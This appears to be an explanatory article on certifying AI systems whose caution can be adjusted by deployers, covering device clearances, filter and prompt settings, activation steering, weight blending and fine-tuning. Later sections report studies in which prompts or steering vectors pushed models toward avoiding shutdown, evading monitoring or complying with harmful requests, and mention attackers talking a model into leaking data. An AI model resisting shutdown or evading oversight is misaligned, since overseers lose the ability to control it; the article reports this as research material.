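# Certifying AI systems whose behavior deployers can adjust

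## What an approval covers and how behavior can change after it

In certification, a body independent of a product's developer examines the product and formally states that it meets a set of written requirements. Regulators attach legal permissions to these statements or examine the product themselves. Certification developed around physical products, many of which stay close to the configuration they had when they left the factory. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often change more after they are sold. A business that buys one can commonly adjust how cautious or blunt it is, and the developer expects the business to do so.

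A dial is a setting that the deployer (the organization that puts the system to use) can move by degrees to change the system's behavior. An operating point is one position of all the dials. Certifying an adjustable system requires deciding which operating points the approval covers and what evidence would justify covering them.

### The parts of an approval

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard from ISO and IEC. It defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, and testing as determining a product's characteristics by following a procedure. If a review of the results shows that the product fulfills the requirements, the reviewing body issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. An attestation is a declaration if it comes from the developer and a certification if it comes from an independent third party. Every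 attestation has a scope, which is the range or characteristics of the objects it covers.

The scope of a certificate is especially important when the product is adjustable. A certificate for "version 3" of an assistant could cover only the settings used in testing, or it could cover any settings a deployer chooses, which is a much broader claim. Neither is a legal guarantee by itself, as ISO/IEC note. Permission to sell comes from legislation.

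The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through 510(k) notification, in which the developer shows that a moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA "clears" such devices and reserves "approval" for a more demanding procedure, but either decision permits the developer to sell the device.

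In one such decision, FDA (2026) cleared a tool from the company Bayesian Health that monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its intended use, meaning the purpose the developer states for the product, is to help clinicians detect sepsis developing within 24 hours in adults in acute care. The tool displays a flag, "Sepsis Risk High", and clinicians must not rely on the flag alone. The company required in advance that the tool flag more than 80% of hospital stays with sepsis and leave unflagged more than 80% of those without, with the lower end of each 95% confidence interval also above 80%. It then tested the tool on 7,732 stays at four hospitals. The tool left 89.5% of the stays without sepsis unflagged, which met the requirement. It flagged 185 of the 233 stays with sepsis in time, or 79.4% (interval 74.2% to 84.6%), which did not. FDA still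 cleared the tool as equivalent to an earlier sepsis tool, based on the totality of its performance. The clearance letter permits the company to market the device and limits the finding of equivalence to the stated indications for use.

So even a requirement that a developer fixes beforehand can be relaxed when the approval decision is made. The evidence also covers less than the permission might suggest. Those percentages all describe one algorithm at a single alert threshold, and a hospital could not use them to work out how the tool would perform at a lower threshold. The label states some other limits of the testing. When FDA (2023) cleared a tool that looks for fractured vertebrae on chest X-rays, the developer, Annalise-AI, had tested it only on images of upright patients, and the indications for use warn that performance may differ for patients lying down.

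*Meaning of intended uses*, a section of the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. The developer's own words can show that intent, but so can the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A developer that ships a product with a reckless setting would therefore probably struggle to argue that it never meant anyone to use that setting.

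### Updates, learning and dials

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. An AI system's behavior can still change afterward if the developer updates it, it learns from new data, or a deployer adjusts a setting.

Device law has the most detailed rules on updates. A developer must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA approves together with the device, can exempt changes that the developer listed in advance. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) illustrates the filing rule with two hypothetical changes to a surgical robot that has paired position sensors and halts when their readings differ by more than a threshold.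 In the first case, the manufacturer widens the specification for how far the instrument's tip may travel before the robot stops. This requires a new filing, even though the manufacturer's own analysis found the extra travel safe. In the second, the manufacturer also alters the threshold settings to prevent needless halts, but the tip still stops within the distance that the cleared specification allows. This does not by itself require a new filing, even though it changes a safety control.

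For the second robot, FDA allows a threshold to change as long as a stated outcome stays within its limit, which is close to approving a range. But the guidance is for manufacturers and does not discuss a hospital changing a setting on a machine it already owns.

FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes between locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, until someone deliberately updates it. An adaptive algorithm changes its own behavior through a defined learning process, so the same scan might produce different answers in January and June. The algorithm first learns how to change, for example from new cases, and the update takes effect when the new version goes into use. Such changes can be intended to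 better suit the local patient population or one physician's preferences, according to FDA. The AI devices the agency had authorized at the time were typically locked.

A locked algorithm can have dials, which are settings that let a deployer change its behavior. Write the output as f(x, d), where x is the input and d is the position of the dial. The function f stays the same in a locked system and changes over time in an adaptive one. In a locked system, the same x and d always give the same result, and a deployer can get a different result by changing d. Most language models, which are AI systems that produce text, choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question in two ways. Such a model can still count as locked if, for a given x and d, the probabilities of its possible answers stay the same until someone updates it.

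The chest X-ray tool is a simple case. Its algorithm gives each image a score, and the tool flags images above a cutoff. FDA published results for the same trained algorithm at two cutoffs, from a test on 272 images with a fracture and 317 without. At 0.3849, the tool flagged 89.3% of the images with a fracture and correctly left 89.0% of the others unflagged. At 0.4834, the figures were 85.3% and 90.9%. The higher cutoff missed 11 more fractures and avoided 6 false alarms.

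Deployers can adjust an AI system's threshold only if the product lets them. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* evaluated two commercial products at the manufacturers' default thresholds, partly because user-adjustable thresholds were not available for both. It still calls calibration to each institution's needs essential.

### Why acceptable behavior can be a range

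There are good reasons to want that access. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a retrospective study at several sites, found that the best threshold for one cancer-detection algorithm was 16 on a Philips machine, 30 on a GE machine and 37 on a Siemens machine. When the researchers replaced a common threshold with a separate one for each machine, the algorithm flagged 12.7% of examinations instead of 18.6%, and it caught slightly more of the cancers. Two clinics with different machines should therefore run this algorithm at different thresholds, and a rule requiring both to use the same one would make at least one of them worse off.

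The appropriate setting depends on purpose as well as equipment. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a Korean eye-screening product at a threshold meant to catch 99% of disease, because a missed case in screening generally matters more than a false alarm. Even in screening, extra sensitivity eventually becomes hard to defend. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* sets the limit where one more percentage point of sensitivity raises the share of images with an alert by more than one percentage point. That limit is the researchers' own expert consensus, and another group might set a different one, but any such rule separates a range of defensible settings from the indefensible ones beyond it.

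The same reasoning applies to language models, though caution in conversation is harder to measure than a missed fracture. AI researchers call a system aligned when it behaves as the people it serves and the people responsible for it legitimately want. Those people can want different things. A help desk for pharmacists wants a direct answer about the maximum dose of a sedative, while a homework service for teenagers has good reason to want a refusal. Both preferences are legitimate, so a developer that hard-coded either answer would fail one of the deployers. Other requirements apply to both deployers, whose systems must not invent a dose or reveal one user's messages to another.

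### A hospital messaging assistant

Suppose a developer sells hospitals an assistant, built on a language model, that reads messages from patients and either answers them or passes them to a clinician. The assistant has one dial, for caution, which runs from 0, where it answers freely, to 1, where it refers nearly everything to a clinician.

In March 2026, FDA gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up development and review. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June, FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, which composes text or images. An assistant that only booked appointments might not count as a device, since Congress excluded software for a health facility's administrative support. One that gives patients advice about symptoms and drugs would be much harder to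 exclude.

A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask an assistant whose dial is set near 0 whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. For most adults the answer is yes, but if the assistant gives that answer and overlooks the prescription, the patient may bleed internally. A referral to a nurse would probably prevent the bleeding.

With the dial near 1, the assistant refers the ibuprofen question to the nurse, along with several hundred others about whether to take a tablet with food. The nurse's queue grows, and it includes a message from a patient whose face has gone numb on one side. If referred messages wait their turn, the assistant's caution has delayed the treatment of a possible stroke. The harm from such delays is well documented. In its submission for a brain-scan triage tool that FDA (2026) cleared, the developer Harrison-AI cites a limit of 4.5 hours from the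 first symptoms for clot-dissolving treatment. It also cites research on the surgical removal of clots, in which every four minutes of delay was associated with greater disability after 90 days for one patient in 100.

Clinicians have limited attention even when a tool works as its developer intended. In the test of the sepsis tool, 221 of 1,895 flags were for patients who had sepsis in the relevant period, so there were between seven and eight false flags for each correct one. An assistant that refers nearly everything to clinicians would add to this kind of load.

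Neither end of the caution dial is safe, so a certifier who tests the assistant at 0 and finds it tolerable cannot infer that every more cautious setting is at least as good. The best setting depends on the hospital. A transplant clinic, whose patients take many interacting drugs and whose nurses answer messages around the clock, might reasonably choose 0.8. A rural physiotherapy practice, where a message referred on Friday waits until Monday, might choose 0.3. Both should require the assistant, at any setting, to tell anyone who describes the signs of a stroke to call an ambulance at once.

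The certified range is the set of operating points at which an approval says the system meets its requirements, and it can be as small as one point. A certifier could approve the assistant only at 0.5. The testing would then resemble that of the sepsis tool, but neither clinic would get the setting it needs, and any adjustment would take the assistant outside the approval. A certifier could instead approve a list of points, which has precedents. For the brain-scan tool, FDA published results at ten operating points, five for scans in thin slices and five for thicker ones. The tool detects 89.2% of strokes and correctly leaves 84.1% of other scans unflagged at the first point, compared with 78.1% and 91.9% at the last. But a list with 0.5 and 0.7 doesn't help a hospital that wants 0.6. The remaining option is to approve every point in an interval, such as 0.2 to 0.8, and let each hospital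 choose. That approval would cover many more points than anyone will ever test, so the certifier would need both enough test cases at the points it does test and some reason to believe that the assistant does no worse between them.

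## The settings that let deployers change a model's behavior

The hospital assistant's caution dial runs from 0 to 1, but a certifier can't tell from those numbers how the dial changes the system. A developer could build it as a cutoff on a score, a choice between written instructions, or a change to the model's internal calculations. A certifier can work out how the system behaves between two tested settings for some of these mechanisms, but needs more tests for others.

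### Decision thresholds

The chest X-ray tool is a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into classes. Here s(x) is the score a classifier gives an input x, and t is the threshold. The hospital assistant could use a classifier to score messages for urgency and refer a message to a nurse whenever s(x) ≥ t. A lower threshold makes the assistant more cautious.

Suppose a certifier tests it on twelve messages. The four urgent ones score 0.92, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.34. The eight routine ones score 0.66, 0.48, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04.

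| Threshold | Urgent messages referred | Urgent messages missed | Routine messages referred (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Raising the threshold can only remove referrals, so the number of missed cases never falls and the number of false alarms never rises. At any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, the classifier must miss either one or two of these urgent messages. The certifier can find the results at every threshold from a single test run, because the scores don't depend on the threshold. Although the threshold is continuous, the results change in jumps, and every threshold from 0.42 to 0.48 refers the same messages. Twelve messages are far too few to predict the results for the next thousand.

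### Content filters

Developers often put classifiers around a language model to catch harmful text. The classifier scores the user's message or the model's answer, and the system blocks the text if the score reaches the deployer's threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters on the company's enterprise platform, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, the filters compute one score from 0 to 1 for the probability of harm and another for its severity, then rate each score as negligible, low, medium or high. The deployer can block text rated low or above, medium or above, or only high, or can turn blocking off.

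The same filter setting can block different text depending on where it is applied. At the strictest setting, "block most", the enterprise platform's programming interface (API) blocks text by default if either its probability score or its severity score is at least low. Google's web console uses only the probability. In one of Google's sample outputs, a response has a hate speech probability of 0.11, which is negligible, and a severity of 0.28, which is low. The hate speech filter would block that response under the API's default method but not under the console's. A certificate that records the setting only as "block most" would therefore be ambiguous.

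Default settings also differ between providers. On the Gemini API, Google's *Safety settings* gives "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, on the grounds that the models are inherently safe enough for most uses. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of its Foundry platform, gives medium severity as the default. Any customer can set Microsoft's filters to low, medium or high, but turning one off requires the company's approval. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as harms against which built-in protections are always active, whatever settings deployers choose.

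These limits restrict how far a deployer can adjust a setting, and the deployer's own managers can add more. On Microsoft's platform, administrators can require minimum controls for every model in a subscription. Office software now has a similar setting. According to the blog post *INFO* (kurtsh, 2026), IT administrators can adjust harmful-content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot so that police, lawyers, social workers and medical staff can work with disturbing material.

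A filter's settings are easy to record if the platform stores them. Microsoft's interface stores a set of filter controls as a policy object, which the deployer assigns to a particular deployment of a model. But Microsoft's older platform also accepts a filter configuration with each request, which overrides the stored one for that call, so an auditor who read only the stored configuration could miss the override.

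Filters act on text and don't change the model. If a filter blocks the assistant's answer about ibuprofen, the patient gets no answer, and the model doesn't generate a more careful one. The developer would have to write extra software to pass the blocked message to a nurse.

### System prompts and written safety policies

A system prompt is text from the deployer that the software places before each conversation. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, so different instructions lead to different probabilities without any change to the model. A written safety policy works the same way. The deployer describes which requests to answer, refuse or refer, and either the main model or a separate checking model receives that description with each message. The deployer can then change the policy by editing a sentence,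 instead of collecting new examples and retraining a classifier.

For the hospital assistant, one policy might be "Refer every question about a drug to a nurse" and another "Refer drug questions only from patients who take other prescription medicines". The first is more cautious, but no sentence is exactly halfway between them. Adding "Always mention common side effects" changes the behavior in a way that doesn't fit on a scale of caution. A developer who wants a dial made of prompts can write, say, five of them in order of caution and offer only those. The developer then has to test whether the model's behavior follows the intended order.

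Developers publish prompts that deployers can use to change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that its GPT-6 Astra model is more likely than earlier ones to stop and ask for clarification, and gives prompts that make it more likely to act on its own. One includes an instruction to leave out unsolicited warnings and approval steps based on hypothetical risks. That instruction is reasonable in a coding tool with a programmer watching, but it might stop the hospital assistant from asking whether the patient takes warfarin.

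The limits of a prompt are also hard to define. OpenAI recommends auditing every file the model can read, because instructions in those files can affect it as well. The same words can also have different effects on different versions of a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1 but did not stop the next version from reasoning first at medium effort and above. A certificate would therefore have to name the model version as well as the prompt.

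### Temperature and reasoning effort

For each possible next token i, a language model computes a number zᵢ called a logit. Software converts the logits into probabilities and then draws a token at random. The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors the leading candidates:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. As T approaches 0, the model picks the first candidate every time. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so it makes a model more or less predictable but not more or less careful. If the most likely answer to the ibuprofen question is wrong, a low temperature makes the assistant give it more consistently. Two related settings shorten the list of candidates before the model picks one. top_k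 keeps the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Temperature, top_p and top_k were for years the standard numerical settings on language models, but the leading developers are withdrawing them. OpenAI tells customers to remove temperature and top_p from requests to GPT-6 models unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. Anthropic tells customers of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit all three, and rejects some values with an error, which alerts the deployer. But OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores these settings for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error, so a hospital's records could show a temperature of 0.2 that the system never used.

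The setting that these companies now promote is reasoning effort. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the effort setting influences how much they write. OpenAI offers up to seven named levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists three for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five, from "low" to "max", and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort may still reason at length about a hard question. Effort also affects what the model does besides reasoning. In long tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort.

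A certifier can test every level of a five-level setting, but the same level name can mean different things on different models. Anthropic calibrates the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, and advises customers to test again before carrying a setting over. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a deployer who switches from Opus to Fable without specifying a level moves up one level. On several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, software can also change the level partway through a conversation.

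Different settings can also affect the same behavior. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists both effort levels and system prompts as ways to influence how much Claude reasons. Testing each of these settings while holding the other fixed would leave most combinations of the two untested.

### Activation steering

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, h, which is the model's internal state at that point. Activation steering adds a chosen vector v to that state while the model runs:

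h' = h + αv

Deployers adjust the model's behavior by setting α. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, a positive α pushes it toward the behavior that v represents, and a negative α pushes it away from that behavior.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) find v by running the model on two sets of prompts, one showing the desired behavior and the other its opposite. They average the internal states at one layer for each set, then subtract the second average from the first. If a state had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) for cautious prompts and (1, 2) for incautious ones, v would be (2, −1). Steering the state (1, 1) with α = 0.5 would give (2, 0.5). Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the method to Turner and colleagues (2023), who used a single pair of prompts. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged over several pairs, and Chen and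 colleagues (2025) automated the writing of the prompts.

The effect on the output is easiest to see in the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze, where a matrix W turns the internal state h directly into logits. The steered logits are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so each logit changes linearly with α, and each unit of α multiplies the odds between two tokens by a fixed factor. If one unit triples the odds of "nurse" over "yes", two units multiply them by nine. The formula sets no limit on α, but too large a value ruins the text. In a full-sized model, steering is usually applied many layers before the output, and the later layers distort this relationship between α and the odds.

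A value of α is also meaningless without the model, the vector, its scaling and the layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built steering vectors for seven behaviors in each of four models. The refusal vector came from 275 prompts, each with a pair of opposed answers. Raj tried every layer at α = −1 and α = 1, then tested nine values from −2 to 2 at each of nine layers around the best one. To compare layers, Raj scaled all the vectors in a layer to the same length m and measured the relative size of the push as |α|m/r, where r is the typical length of the internal state in that layer. If m = 2 and r = 40, setting α = 1 is a 5% push. If r is 10 in another layer with the same m, it is a 20% push. A certificate for "α from 0 to 1" would therefore have to specify all four, or two deployers could both comply and run very different systems.

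### Blending weights and mixing outputs

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, written together as θ. Given two versions of a model with the same architecture, a developer can blend them:

θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

A developer can blend two versions of a model by interpolating between their weights. A setting, λ, controls the blend, giving the first version at λ = 0 and the second at λ = 1. A weight that is 0.20 in the first version and 0.60 in the second becomes 0.30 at λ = 0.25. The developer of the hospital assistant could train one version to answer freely and another to refer nearly every question elsewhere, then let deployers use λ to adjust how cautious the model is. The blended model takes no more compute to run than either original.

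When a setting blends the weights of two versions of a model, a certifier can test both versions, but the blends between them may behave differently. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another. With weights (2, 0) or (0, 2), its output is always 0. Halfway between, the weights are (1, 1) and the output is x. Two versions that pass a test can therefore blend into one that fails it. Developers usually blend versions descended from the same trained model, which tend to combine better, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular blend will pass.

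A developer can also leave the weights alone and combine the two models' predictions while they generate text. Averaging their probabilities for the next token, p = (1−λ)p₀ + λp₁, gives a result between the two models' own probabilities for the same preceding text. Averaging their logits can instead make a token that both models rank second more likely than it is under either model. For example, if the models give three candidate tokens probabilities of (70%, 1%, 29%) and (1%, 70%, 29%), averaging the logits equally raises the third token to about 63%, because each model gives the other's top choice only 1%.

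Averaging the probabilities avoids that problem for single tokens, but not for whole answers. An answer might start with a step that only one model would take and continue with a step that only the other would take. If each step has a probability of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, neither model alone can produce the answer, but averaging them equally at each step produces it a quarter of the time.

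Mixing requires running both models and reading their token probabilities. Deployers who use a hosted model may not have that access. OpenAI, for example, tells customers to stop requesting token probabilities from GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. The deployer, or the developer on its behalf, chooses examples of the desired answers and a loss L(θ), which measures how far the model's answers are from them. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

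θ ← θ − ε∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and ε sets the size of the step. The number of steps works somewhat like a dial, since ten steps usually change a model less than ten thousand, but it has no maximum. Training can always continue from where the last run finished, on the same examples or different ones. The direction depends on the examples, so two hospitals that each run a thousand steps on their own messages end up with different models.

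A developer can bound the range of fine-tuned models by keeping the weights from before and after fine-tuning as θ₀ and θ₁ and using the blending formula to define an adjustable setting between them. The certifier then has a definite set of models to examine. Without such bounds, a certifier could approve a particular fine-tuned model but would struggle to approve the whole range of models that fine-tuning might produce. European law can also treat a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its developer.

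In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) distinguishes changes at training time, which alter the model's parameters, from changes at deployment time, such as prompts and restrictions on tools. If deployers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, the developer keeps the weights and could inspect the examples, cap the number of training steps and test each fine-tuned model before it reaches a patient. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune them without asking the developer.

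### The dials compared

As of late 2026, most of the settings that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft document for ordinary customers take either text or a level chosen from a short list. Continuous settings, other than temperature and classifier thresholds, generally require access to a model's internals.

| Dial | Continuous? | Bounded? | Who can reach it | Is its position recorded? | Can the developer limit it? |
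|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier threshold | Yes | Yes, by the range of scores | Deployers, if the product allows it | If the product logs it | Yes |
| System prompt or written policy | No, it is text | Only in length | Deployers; files and users' messages can add instructions | The text is easy to save, the added instructions less so | Partly, through training and fixed prompts |
| Content filter | No, a few levels | Yes | Deployers and their administrators | Yes if stored as a policy; single requests may override it | Yes |
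| Temperature | Yes | At 0; the developer sets the top | Deployers, on models that still accept it | In each request, if someone keeps it | Yes, or remove it |
| Reasoning effort | No, a few levels | Yes | Deployers, sometimes message by message | In each request, if someone keeps it | Yes |
| Activation steering | Yes | No | Whoever runs the model | Only if the operator logs α, the vector and the layer | Yes if hosted, no if the weights are public |
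| Blended weights | Yes | Yes, if λ stays between 0 and 1 | Whoever holds both sets of weights | The blended file can be kept, but λ needs its own record | Yes if hosted, no if the weights are public |
| Mixed outputs | Yes | Yes, if λ stays between 0 and 1 | Whoever can read both models' probabilities | Only if the operator logs it | Yes if hosted, no if the weights are public |
| Fine-tuning | Nearly, in very small steps | No | Holders of the weights, or customers of a hosted service | If the trainer keeps the examples and settings | Yes if hosted, no if the weights are public |

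By these criteria, the threshold is probably the easiest setting to certify across a range, and fine-tuning the hardest. Reasoning effort is easy to limit and to list, but a certifier would have to retest it with every new model.

### Authorized and unauthorized steerability

The last column matters because people other than the deployer may try to move a dial. Hoscilowicz defines steerability as how effectively engineering interventions can change a system's behavior. Authorized steerability is the ability of builders and users to reliably get the behavior they intend. A hospital relies on it when setting the caution dial to 0.6. Unauthorized steerability is the ability of attackers to get behavior that the system's rules forbid, such as revealing another patient's messages when someone talks the assistant into it.

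Deployers who can add text to a model's prompt can use that access either to suppress unwanted behavior or to encourage it. Hoscilowicz tested versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 on 76 scenarios that check for responses such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short text that either encouraged or forbade such behavior. The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version gave these responses 81.69% of the time with the encouraging text and 2.82% of the time with the forbidding text. The test was small and another AI model did the scoring, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but this gap is nearly 80 points.

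A developer therefore wants a system that responds strongly to authorized people and weakly to everyone else. According to Hoscilowicz, the only widely used way to do this is to keep the weights private and offer the model through an API. The developer can then watch for misuse and update its protections, though attackers can still attack the model through prompts. For models with public weights, researchers have proposed alternatives that include removing dangerous knowledge, releasing models that lose their abilities if someone fine-tunes them, and running models in encrypted form. Hoscilowicz considers models that lose their abilities when fine-tuned a deterrent at best, and encrypted computation is still orders of magnitude too slow.

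Certification adds a case that these definitions don't quite settle. Suppose an assistant is certified for caution settings from 0.2 to 0.8, and a hospital chooses 0.1. The hospital isn't an attacker, and the dial may be working as designed, but the certification doesn't cover that setting. If the developer hosts the assistant, it can have the software reject any value below 0.2. If the weights are public, the developer can only state the limit in the instructions and hope that deployers follow it.

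## What happens to behavior as a setting moves

A limit such as 0.2 to 0.8 on the hospital assistant's caution dial is useful only if the developer knows how the assistant behaves across that range. Researchers have measured models at several positions of activation steering, reasoning effort, temperature and written instructions. Let F(d) be the failure rate at position d, meaning the share of test cases in which the system breaks a stated requirement. For a certifier, the most important result is how F changes along the dial. If F only rises or only falls, the worst setting is at one of the two ends. If F peaks somewhere in between, tests at the ends will miss the worst setting.

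### How far a model can be steered

Raj's steering experiments covered seven behaviors in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Steering every model toward and away from each behavior made 56 cases. For each case, Raj also chose the steering strength that changed the behavior most while keeping losses in other abilities within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Even the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit on every test. Raj then froze the setting and tried it on new questions.

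The average shift in behavior was almost the same on the new questions (12.4 percentage points) as on the first set (12.5). The protected abilities held up less well. Under the 1-point budget, Raj found no usable strength in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed on both behavior and abilities. 40 of 55 passed under the 3-point budget, and 43 of 56 passed under the 5-point budget. Some of the failures at 1 point may be noise, because a test of 1,500 questions can't measure such a small loss precisely.

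Abilities outside the protected tests also declined. At the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia articles. The math result comes from only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Still, a hospital assistant that passed a medical knowledge test at a given steering strength could have become worse at calculating a dose from a patient's weight.

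The February 2026 theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues explains why steering tends to cost something in either direction. Their simplified model has learned its training data perfectly, so any change to its predictions makes them worse on that data. For small α, the increase in its prediction error is approximately

ΔL ≈ ½Vα²

where V measures how much the vector's push varies between the likely next tokens. Doubling a small steering strength therefore roughly quadruples the cost. The researchers found the same U-shaped curve around α = 0 in real language models, using a million tokens of web text. At very large strengths the error levels off, because the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. A patient would then get the same kind of answer whatever the question.

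### Steady change

Many settings change behavior steadily over a limited range. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward five moral concerns. The response was almost linear for care, fairness and sanctity (R² above 0.97), but the same method barely changed authority and loyalty. *PERSONA* (2026) tested ten personality traits at four coefficients from −1 to 2. All three AI judges found that the traits became stronger as the coefficient rose, until some reached a ceiling.

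*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that, without steering, a model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests across nine languages. Steering toward its usual assistant persona at α = 0.75 cut this to 22.9%, and steering away from it at α = −0.5 raised it to 57.7%. The theory predicts an S-shaped curve for this kind of measure, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found that shape when they sampled answers from real models, with exceptions where steering made the models produce strings of punctuation.

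The effect of written instructions can also level off as they become more detailed. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models act as hiring assistants and choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal law. In one condition, the prompt included a company policy that required managers to assess areas such as health and religious observance. The median reduction in the share of unlawful choices across the models was 5.7 percentage points with a short reminder to obey employment law, 10.6 points with a longer reminder that named the laws, and 10.9 points with about 1,700 tokens of legal text.

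If the failure rate only rises or only falls as the setting moves, tests at both ends of the certified range are enough to find its highest value. The certifier still needs some tests in between, because two results can't rule out a peak between them. Both ends matter because different requirements can fail at opposite ends. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning on and in 74 with it off. But the share of answers that arrived within 10 seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. An assistant that must tell a patient to call an ambulance has to choose the right action and answer in time.

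*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts at several temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of flips between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet the models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, possibly because more of their answers were incoherent. A certifier who looked only at the average compliance rate would have picked the least predictable setting as the safest.

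### Sudden jumps and drops

Other curves change abruptly. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 285 prompts in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimeters of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must choose which to deal with first. Four human raters always chose the object, while models often chose the dog. The researchers sampled four answers per prompt at each reasoning effort setting.

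| Model | Answers that put the person or animal first, from least to most reasoning effort |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none 31.1%, low 6.4%, medium 3.7%, high 2.5%, xhigh 3.2%, max 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off 14.1%, low 8.6%, high 6.6%, max 7.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | low 17.5%, high 12.0%, max 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | low 16.9%, high 9.0%, max 5.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | disabled 44.2%, low 46.3%, adaptive 5.1% |
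| Claude Sonnet 5 | reduced 7.1%, default 7.5% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's change comes in the first step. A straight line between its two end settings would put the low setting at about 25%, four times the measured figure. MiniMax M3's rate doesn't drop in the first step, then drops by 41 points in the second. GLM and Kimi change gradually, and Sonnet 5 hardly changes. Li and colleagues don't treat either choice as morally correct, so these are failure rates only if a deployer has a requirement against overprotective answers.

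Steering can produce even narrower transitions. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found a vector associated with pain and offered models a button that only caused harm. The unsteered model never chose the button, but the steered model chose it 75% of the time. At half that steering strength, most choices stayed close to the unsteered model's, and at one and a half times the strength, the pattern reversed when the button's position changed. In tests on small models, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies three points in the range of steering strengths: where the behavior flips, a "sweet spot", and where the output collapses.

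So far, developers seem to need testing, rather than calculation, to find where the collapse comes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five steering vectors in one 35-billion-parameter model. The autonomy and deference vectors both worked better as α increased, then abruptly collapsed. The autonomy vector still worked at α = 3, where the deference vector had already collapsed. Neither the length of a vector nor the depth of its layer predicted which kind of response curve it would have.

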